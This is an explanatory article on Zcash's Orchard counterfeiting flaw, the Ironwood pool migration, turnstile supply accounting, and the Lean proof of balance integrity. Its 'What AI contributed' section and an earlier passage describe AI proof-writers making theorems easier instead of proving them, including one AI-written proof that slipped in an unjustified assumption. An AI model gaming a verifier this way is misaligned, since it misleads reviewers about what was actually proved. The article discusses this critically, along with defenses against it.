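Wilcox and colleagues based their judgement on the years of expert review, Hornby's skill and tools, and the quick repair, which they said had sharply limited the opportunity for an attack. The repair did so for the period after Hornby found the flaw, when the danger was greatest because a capable new model had just come out. But the 70 hours between his report and the soft fork were only about 0.2% of the time that the flaw was live.

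The size of the pool is better evidence, though it isn't in the disclosure. Someone who could forge unlimited ZEC could have emptied Orchard, and nobody did. An attacker could still have withdrawn forged coins a little at a time, or spent them inside the pool.

An attacker also had much less to gain for most of the four years, although the sum was still large. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that ZEC rose from about $45 to around $700 in the last months of 2025. At those prices, 4 million ZEC would have been worth $180 million and $2.8 billion respectively. "Unlikely" seems a fair judgement, but it rests on guesses about how many people could have found the flaw and what they would have done with it.

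### Who loses if there are forged coins

Suppose that 100 coins enter a pool and someone forges 10 more inside it. Wallets now hold 110 coins that all look genuine, but the turnstile will let only 100 out. The world outside the pool never receives more than the 100 coins it put in. Ten coins have to stay behind, and whose they are depends on the order in which people leave:

| Order of leaving | Forged coins that get out | Honest coins left behind |
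|---|---|---|
| Forger first | 10 | 10 |
| Random order (average) | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Forger last | 0 | 0 |

The turnstile counts amounts and does not distinguish forged coins from real ones. If the pool is short, whoever leaves last bears the loss, as Galaxy Research correctly says. ZODL tells users that genuine funds will cross into Ironwood and that any counterfeits will be stranded, but that is right only if the forger leaves last.

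In the replies to the disclosure of 4 June, one user asked who would compensate the people affected, whether innocent holders would lose their money, and whether developers should identify the counterfeits and destroy them. Nobody can identify the counterfeits, so developers can't destroy them. Under the network's rules, innocent holders could lose money. ZODL's *Ironwood*, a guide for users of its wallet, says their funds are safe whether or not they migrate. This is probably true, but it assumes that no large amount of forged ZEC exists.

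### How Ironwood closed Orchard

Before the flaw was discovered, the turnstile limited withdrawals from Orchard but not payments within the pool. A forger could have paid a merchant in Orchard with forged ZEC, and the merchant could have used it to pay someone else. More ZEC than the official supply could therefore have been in use, even though not all of the excess could have left Orchard.

Ironwood stopped this on Tuesday 28 July 2026, when it activated at block 3,428,143 as part of the NU6.3 upgrade. Each transaction has a public field, valueBalance, that records the net amount it moves into or out of a shielded pool. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* reports Bowe's explanation that the upgrade constrains this field for Orchard to keep out new payments. ZEC sent to an existing Orchard address now goes into the Ironwood pool, so users can keep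 their addresses.

Owners can still rearrange their own coins inside Orchard. Before a migration, ZODL's wallet splits a balance into smaller pieces by sending a transaction from the user to themselves. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* described a stricter proposal in June, under which nodes would have rejected any transaction that created a new note in Orchard. Allowing owners to split notes doesn't weaken the count, because splitting adds no value and the owner still can't pay anyone else without going through the turnstile.

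Bitcoinist also reports Wilcox's complaint that almost everyone was confusing the claim that nobody ever created counterfeit coins with the claim that the current supply is sound. Wilcox wanted to establish the second claim. He argued that from Ironwood's first block, anyone running a node could verify that no more than the official supply, then about 16 million ZEC, was circulating, even if someone had forged an unlimited amount in Orchard.

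His argument works. After activation, a coin in Orchard is of no use for paying anyone until it leaves, and the coins that leave can't exceed the public balance. This gives an upper limit on the supply that doesn't depend on how many people migrate or on what a forger decides to do. Wilcox put the limit for Orchard at 4.5 million ZEC, but the balance was lower by the time the upgrade activated:

| Date in 2026 | Left in Orchard (ZEC) | In Ironwood (ZEC) |
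|---|---|---|
| Early June, at disclosure | More than 4 million | Not yet open |
| 28 July, at activation | About 3.66 million | 0 |
| 28 July, some hours later | About 3.6 million | 40,207 |
| 30 July | About 3.29 million | 410,000 to 413,000 |

The first figure is from The Defiant, the 40,207 ZEC and the balance beside it are from The Block, and the rest are from Galaxy Research. Galaxy calculated that about 11% of Orchard's old balance had moved in two days. The true share may be closer to 10%, because Orchard had shrunk by only about 370,000 ZEC. Some of the ZEC in Ironwood probably came from transparent addresses or from Sapling. A public tracker shows the current balances.

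Orchard had a net outflow of at least 340,000 ZEC between the disclosure and the activation. On 11 June, according to the news site AMBCrypto, the blockchain analysis firm Arkham flagged a single withdrawal of around 40,000 ZEC, roughly 1% of the pool. It may have been made by a nervous investor or an exchange reorganising its funds. One user had warned in reply to the disclosure that a quick attacker could move fake coins out before honest holders moved their real ones. The turnstile would have allowed that, and the people who stayed in Orchard would have borne the loss.

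### Whether the count can prove that nobody forged coins

Wilcox and colleagues had hoped to show more than a sound supply, writing on 4 June that a new pool and turnstile accounting could "prove the non-existence of counterfeit Zcash in the Orchard pool". After the upgrade, Galaxy Research similarly wrote that if Orchard emptied without the turnstile detecting any excess, this would prove that nobody had used the flaw.

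Lost coins spoil this argument. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* expects that migration will never reach 100%, because some owners have lost their keys and others will leave small balances behind. Let *F* be the number of forged coins and *U* the number of coins, real or forged, that never leave. If the turnstile never has to block anyone, the public balance ends at

*B* = *U* − *F*

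Everyone can see *B* but nobody knows *U*, so the ledger can show the same totals with or without forged coins. In the earlier example of a pool with 100 real coins, if there are no forged coins and owners lose 5, then 95 leave and the balance ends at 5. If someone forges 10 coins and owners lose 15, then 95 still leave and the balance still ends at 5.

The formula also shows that Galaxy's test is backwards. If the balance reached zero, *F* would have to equal *U*. Orchard was the main shielded pool for four years, so somebody almost certainly lost some coins there. A completely empty pool would therefore be strong evidence that someone had used the flaw and that forged coins had left in place of the lost ones.

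The turnstile blocks a withdrawal only if the forged coins outnumber the coins that never leave the pool. The table shows how much a forger could have taken without triggering a block, for three guesses at the share of Orchard's 3.66 million ZEC that will never leave. Dollar values use the late-July price.

| Share that never moves | Forged ZEC that could go unnoticed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,600 | $17 million |
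| 5% | 183,000 | $85 million |
| 10% | 366,000 | $170 million |

So the count could eventually rule out very large-scale forgery, but it might never reveal a forger who took a few tens of millions of dollars. In that case, no honest holder who tried to withdraw coins would lose anything, because the forged coins would only have replaced coins that nobody could spend.

The news site BSC News reports that the developers think that if nobody tries to withdraw more than the pool's remaining balance, this will be strong evidence that the flaw was never used, because anyone with counterfeits would have good reason to move them before migration ends. Forgers do have that incentive, but an early withdrawal of forged coins would not reveal a shortfall. On 30 July someone could have withdrawn 3 million forged ZEC and left the balance above zero. The shortfall would show only later, when honest holders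 tried to withdraw more than was left. The lack of a visible shortfall in the first days of migration was therefore almost no evidence that the flaw went unused. It will become useful evidence only when the balance is low and most active holders have moved.

A blocked withdrawal would be much more informative. The corrected circuit accepts only notes that are in the pool, so a valid proof for more ZEC than the pool's balance would show that the pool contained false value. It would not show who forged the coins or when, and would give only a minimum for the amount. Developers would also need to rule out a bug in the turnstile's accounting, which had one as recently as April, and forgery through an Orchard flaw that nobody has found yet. Nodes don't add rejected transactions to the ledger, so somebody would have to save the transaction and publish it.

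ZODL correctly says that the migration tracker measures adoption, not whether the supply is sound. But the same article says readers needn't wait for full migration to be confident "that no inflation occurred". Wilcox complained about this confusion. The turnstile guarantees that the supply in circulation is within the limit today, but it provides very little evidence about what happened inside Orchard before June.

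Sprout is a discouraging precedent. It also had a counterfeiting flaw, and ZODL notes that the turnstile counted its coins too, as users moved them to Sapling. Sprout still contains funds years later, so the count is still incomplete.

Migration may reveal more about theft, because many owners won't discover that a stolen note can no longer be spent until they try to move it to Ironwood. A wave of failed migrations would be a warning sign, but a single failure would prove little because, as OSV points out, the owner couldn't necessarily tell this kind of theft from ordinary key theft.

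### What migration reveals

The coins can be counted only because the amounts are public. When Alice moves her savings from Orchard to Ironwood, the ledger shows the amount but not who sent or received it. If she moves 137.42 ZEC at once, an exchange that sold her exactly that amount could guess the transfer is hers.

Nym, a company that sells a virtual private network (VPN), raised another objection. Most wallets reach Zcash through a server run by someone else, which can see the user's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. The server normally can't see the amount of a shielded payment, but it can during migration. Nym therefore warns that users who don't hide their connection will reveal how much they hold and link it to their identity.

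Nym has an interest in saying so because it was promoting its VPN with a free month for Zcash users. Its warning is also too broad. The public ledger contains no IP addresses, so only the server and anyone watching the connection can see the link, and the transfer reveals a user's whole balance only if they move it all at once. Nym's *Network privacy for Zcash* is more careful, and explains that wallets also expose information about their connections in ordinary use, with Ironwood as the clearest current example.

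The developers accept the main point. ZODL strongly recommends that users send their migration through Tor, a free network that hides IP addresses, and says that otherwise the server could link their IP address to the amounts. Where Tor isn't available, it suggests a trusted VPN such as Nym. Its wallet also offers to split a balance into several smaller transfers, sent at varying times and through a different server from the one it uses to read the ledger. This can take a couple of hours for a small balance and longer for a large one. Users can choose a single immediate transfer instead, but it reveals the full amount.

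These measures make it harder to connect the transfers, but each amount is still public. Someone who suspects that several transfers belong together can add them up, particularly if few other people are migrating at the time.

ZODL sets no deadline for leaving Orchard, and Galaxy Research thinks holders face a dilemma. Leaving early avoids the risk of a shortfall, but the first coins to reach Ironwood have less privacy because few others are there. Holders can reduce this problem by waiting to spend their coins, since a coin's privacy depends on how many others have arrived by the time it is spent. Early movers who spend soon after arriving give up the most privacy.

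## The machine-checked proof of the new pool

On 28 July 2026, the day Ironwood opened, Project Tachyon announced a machine-checked proof that nobody can secretly forge ZEC in the new pool. The proof consists of more than 2,700 theorems in Lean, and three teams worked on it for over a month. The Block quotes Sean Bowe as saying the work was "eliminating all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. Bowe was claiming that no such bugs remained, whereas Wilcox had said only that the Mythos audit found no more serious bugs.

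CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026) names three people involved: Daira-Emma Hopwood of ZODL, Gregor Mitscha-Baude of zkSecurity, and Tal Derei, whom it places on the Zcash team. The three teams were therefore probably Project Tachyon, zkSecurity and ZODL.

### What the theorem says

The property is called balance integrity. Over the whole life of the pool,

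total value paid out ≤ total value paid in

The turnstile already enforces this inequality on the public totals by blocking withdrawals, even in a pool full of forged notes. A theorem therefore adds something only if it shows that the inequality holds whenever every payment passes the cryptographic checks, even if nodes never block a withdrawal.

The usual argument for such a property goes one payment at a time. Suppose that at some moment

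value of unspent notes = value paid in − value paid out

The equation holds for an empty pool, where all three numbers are zero. It still holds after the next payment if the payer spends only notes that are in the pool and that nobody has spent before, and if the sums balance. If every payment meets these conditions, the equation always holds. The unspent notes can't be worth less than zero, so the value paid out can't exceed the value paid in.

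That last step depends on the circuit limiting the size of every amount, and the proof has to show that it does. Circuits use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so a very large number can act as a negative one. Without a limit, Alice could turn her 5 ZEC note into one note of 105 and another of −100. The sums would balance, and she could spend the 105.

The argument also requires the new pool to start without forged notes. Ironwood's design book (Zcash, 2026) specifies a list of commitments and a set of nullifiers separate from Orchard's. A forger may have created excess notes in Orchard before June 2026, and the corrected circuit would treat them like any others. A proof about the corrected circuit therefore can't show that the old pool is sound.

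### What the proof takes for granted

Any proof of balance for this design must assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. The main one is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the whole number that one point on an elliptic curve must be multiplied by to give another.

Nodes check the sums by adding commitments of the form

amount × *G* + *r* × *H*

where *G* and *H* are fixed points on the curve and *r* is a random number. Suppose someone discovered that *G* = 3*H*. A commitment to 5 ZEC with *r* = 4 is 5*G* + 4*H*, or 19*H*. But 6*G* + 1*H* is also 19*H*, so the same commitment could pass for 6 ZEC. With real curves the multiplier is an enormous number that nobody knows how to find.

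A large enough quantum computer could find it. Zcash's design book warns that an attacker with such a computer might forge notes even after the network had moved to a safer proof system, by claiming false contents for an old commitment. Ironwood wallets therefore compute the random part of each new note's commitment from the note's contents, including its amount and address. A future protocol could check that calculation and reject a note with altered contents. The change does not make today's payments any less vulnerable to a quantum computer.

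The design also relies on hash functions. In the textbook version of such a proof, the checker sends the payer random challenges. A Zcash payer instead computes them by hashing the proof so far, and the security argument treats the results as if they were random. Security also requires that nobody can feasibly find two different notes with the same commitment.

Nobody has proved these assumptions. Cryptographers think the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves is hard because they have attacked it for about forty years without finding a practical way to solve it. This evidence resembles that from a clean audit, but it comes from far more reviewers, who all worked on the same short, public problem.

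### How a missing equation stops the proof

Orchard's old flaw shows how an attempted proof exposes a missing constraint. In a three-digit version of the faulty multiplication, the address's base is *B* and the secret key *k* has binary digits *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, so *k* = 4*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃. Each step doubles the running total and, if the digit is 1, adds the base in that step's own cell, *b*₁, *b*₂ or *b*₃. The theorem to prove is that the final total equals *k* × *B* for every set of numbers that satisfies the circuit's equations.

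1. Putting the three steps together gives a total of 4*d*₁*b*₁ + 2*d*₂*b*₂ + *d*₃*b*₃.
2. The circuit requires *b*₁ = *b*₂ and *b*₂ = *b*₃, so the total is (4*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃) × *b*₁.
3. The number in brackets is *k*, so the total is *k* × *b*₁.
4. The theorem needs *k* × *B*, so it remains to show that *b*₁ = *B*.

The old circuit had no equation linking *b*₁ to *B*, so Lean reports *b*₁ = *B* as an unproved goal. The corrected circuit contains that equation, and the last step of the proof takes one line.

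The proof can't be finished until someone explains where the base came from, even if nobody suspects a problem with it. An auditor would have had to think of asking. The unproved goal also points to the attack, which is to choose a *b*₁ different from *B*. With *B* = 7, *b*₁ = 14 and *k* = 3, the total is 3 × 14 = 42, which is the correct answer for the key 6, since 6 × 7 = 42.

A proof can get stuck even when the circuit has no bug, because the missing fact may follow from equations elsewhere in the circuit that whoever is writing the proof still has to find. One bad way to get past the obstacle is to add the missing fact to the theorem as an assumption, much as the AI-written part of zkSecurity's earlier proof did with empty messages. Another is to write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step. Anyone can search a proof for "sorry", but an unjustified assumption is harder to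 notice because most theorems need some assumptions.

Verification has exposed serious flaws in other systems. *ZKsync Airbender Security*, by the security firm Veridise, describes how the firm checked the circuits of Airbender, software that proves other programs ran correctly. Veridise's tool verified 21 of the 26 circuits, and the whole engagement, which also used random testing, found three critical soundness bugs. Calling Airbender "formally verified" would have obscured the fact that the tool did not verify the other five circuits.

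The method can also find errors in a design before anyone writes the program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes starting a proof for the Monad blockchain when the rules existed only as a document. One of the bugs found this way was a balance check that covered only the sender.

### How this differs from a search

StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026), about another hidden pool, explains that Lean either accepts a property for all cases or rejects the proof. Testing can't come close to covering all cases, because a single cell in Orchard's circuit can hold any of about 10⁷⁶ numbers and an attacker may choose all the free cells together. A proof covers every choice at once by using letters in place of specific numbers, as in the example above.

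The value of a search that finds nothing depends on its detection rate. A finished proof leaves doubt about whether the theorem describes the live system and states the property people wanted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a counterfeiting flaw, and the flaw would make the theorem false in 95% of those 200. The proof would fail for 190 of them. The other 10 would get a proof along with the 800 sound systems, so about 1.2% of the proofs would be misleading. A review that detects 25% of flaws would miss 150 of the 200, so a system it cleared would still have a 15.8% chance of a flaw.

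The 95% is only an illustration, and a careless translation or specification could make the true figure much lower. After an ordinary audit, a missed flaw could be anywhere, but with a machine-checked proof, reviewers know where to look for the remaining errors. They can concentrate on the main statement, its definitions and assumptions, and the link to the code, without rechecking the thousands of steps in between.

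### From Lean to the running circuit

oxarbitrage's proof of May 2026 had left out the deployed circuit's equations, and zkSecurity's first version relied on a translation of them that no program had checked.

It is easy to make a mistake when translating a Halo2 circuit into Lean. In Halo2, an equation applies only to the rows of the circuit's table where programmers have switched it on. zkSecurity warns that a loop that ends one row too early can leave the last cells unconstrained. A translator might reasonably assume that the equation applies to every row and write it that way in Lean. The proof would then succeed, but it would be about a different circuit from the one in use.

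By 14 July zkSecurity was working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version that a program would check against Halo2's equations. Software builds the circuit's table before anyone makes a payment, and the nodes' verifying key comes from that table. If a program exports the table to Lean, as Nethermind's Halva does for Halo2 circuits, an equation missing from the live circuit will also be missing from the Lean copy, so it matters little how the source code or the compiler produced the table. People still have to trust the exporting program, and Axiom says people need to review both the extraction and the specification in its own circuit proofs.

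It is less clear how much of this plan the proof announced two weeks later achieved. The Block and Zcash's design book both describe the verification as done, but neither explains how the theorems connect to the code. That connection also had to account for the minor changes Ironwood made to the Orchard circuit that zkSecurity had translated.

zkSecurity later spent three weeks auditing the Ironwood proof itself, and its list of reports dates the "Adversarial Testing of the Ironwood Formal Verification" to 4 September. zkSecurity's *ZK/SEC Quarterly* (2026) introduces an article about this audit with a warning about proofs in general. What a proof covers, what it assumes and how it relates to the real program all lie outside the machine's check.

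So even if a program now compares the circuits, people have to decide whether it compares the right things. People also have to review the specification, which was the other limit of the earlier work. No tool can remove that need, because Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one Zcash's users need. zkSecurity knew the subject better than almost anyone, but one of its staff had worked on the proof, so a review by a firm that had no part in the proof would add more independent evidence.

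Fixing a flaw in the live circuit would require a new verifying key and another hard fork. Zcash does not appear to have had such an emergency between July and early December.

Other verified software has failed in each of these places. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system whose makers had announced a project to verify all its core processor circuits. The proofs gave strong guarantees, but only for certain parts of the system. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, an encryption library, after its maker, Cryspen, had said that nobody had found any. Two were in the mathematical specification, so even code that matched it would have been wrong. Symbolic Software and Cryspen were in an open dispute, but readers can check the bugs against the public code.

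The fault can also lie in the software that a proved program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding random inputs to a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean software that it ran on. That error matters less for Zcash, whose nodes don't run on Lean. The equivalent risk for them is a bug in the Rust compiler or in the libraries that Zebra uses.

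### Why the team left out the node software

Project Tachyon concentrated on bugs in the specification. As CoinMarketCap summarises the reasoning, undetectable counterfeiting bugs can exist only there, because anyone can find the effects of a software bug later by replaying the chain's history.

This makes sense only if "specification" includes the circuit. Orchard's written specification was correct, but replaying the ledger could not reveal a forgery because the false proofs were valid for the faulty circuit. If the circuit is right but a node accepts an invalid proof by mistake, the ledger keeps that proof, and a program without the same mistake can reject it years later. Zebra and zcashd use the same Orchard library, so running one after the other might not be enough.

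A detectable bug may still do great harm. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) relays a comparison with a 2010 Bitcoin bug that let someone create 184 billion counterfeit bitcoins. People noticed immediately because the amounts were public, and the network rolled back the ledger to undo the damage. If nobody replayed Zcash's history for a year, a forger could sell counterfeit coins in the meantime, and a rollback would cancel a year of legitimate payments.

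Proving the node software correct is a separate job. *Grant Application*, a June 2026 proposal to Zcash Community Grants, asked for $30,000 to prove at least eighteen theorems about Zebra's arithmetic and the code that reads transactions. Some would show that Zebra can't crash while reading data. The September 2026 flaw caused this kind of crash, but the missing check was in a shared library, so a proof limited to Zebra's own code might not have caught it. The applicants also offered to recheck every proof automatically whenever the code changed, since the proofs would otherwise soon describe an old version.

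### What AI contributed

Project Tachyon said that AI had cut the time needed to produce such proofs from years to weeks. CoinMarketCap describes large language models writing proofs under human guidance, with Lean checking the results.

This division of labour suits AI well. Lean rejects any faulty proof a model writes, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The model can try again thousands of times without adding to the reviewers' work. A security audit has no such automatic check on what a model reports or misses.

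A model may still make the theorem easier instead of proving the original. Axiom guards against this with a Lean tool that checks whether the AI has tampered with the theorem it was given. People can then concentrate on the statements, but a model that also writes the definitions can weaken a theorem without changing its wording. For example, if the definition of "valid payment" requires too little, a correct proof about valid payments will prove less than it should.

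The claim about speed is plausible. Ironwood opened 60 days after Hornby found the Orchard flaw, and by then zkSecurity had produced its first proof of the whole circuit. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar method, in which AI agents write Lean proofs about real encryption code and anyone can recheck them. Still, "years" is an estimate of how long people would have taken without AI, and nobody has done the same job without it. The Ironwood teams also started with a detailed specification, zkSecurity's tools and its earlier translation.

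More than 2,700 theorems in just over a month is roughly 80 a day, but the count is a poor measure of the amount of work because many theorems in a Lean project are small steps that take a line or two. A single wrong definition could undermine hundreds of them.

### What balance integrity does not cover

The inequality only compares totals, so it doesn't rule out theft. If someone steals Alice's note and withdraws it, the pool has still paid out no more than it took in. The 2014 Zerocash paper used a stricter definition of balance, in which no attacker can end up with more money than they put in or received from others. To rule out theft in Ironwood, a proof must also show that only a note's owner can spend it. Proving the multiplication check correct would rule out the method of theft that the Orchard flaw had allowed.

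The inequality would hold even for a pool that rejected every withdrawal, so users also need completeness, the guarantee that an honest payer can always make a valid proof. zkSecurity had proved completeness for its translation of the Orchard circuit.

The theorem also does not cover privacy, since a pool could publish every name and amount and still have balance integrity. It does not cover wallets either, because a wallet can lose its owner's keys or show the wrong balance without changing the pool's total.

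### The older pools

Wilcox had said on 7 July that the developers were close to a proof for "the latest Zcash shielded pools". By "pools" he may have meant to include Orchard with its corrected circuit. Ironwood reuses most of that circuit, so much of the proof should apply to Orchard payments made since June, but not to earlier activity in that pool.

The theorem announced in July does not cover the Sapling or Sprout pools. Sapling has a different circuit and an older proof system whose parameters came from a ceremony, so a proof for it would also have to assume that at least one participant in the ceremony destroyed their secret. Developers have proposed closing the Sprout pool, which would make a proof for it less useful.

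Coins from all three older pools can still move into Ironwood. ZEC forged in Sapling could therefore enter Ironwood, up to Sapling's public balance, and would count there as value paid in.
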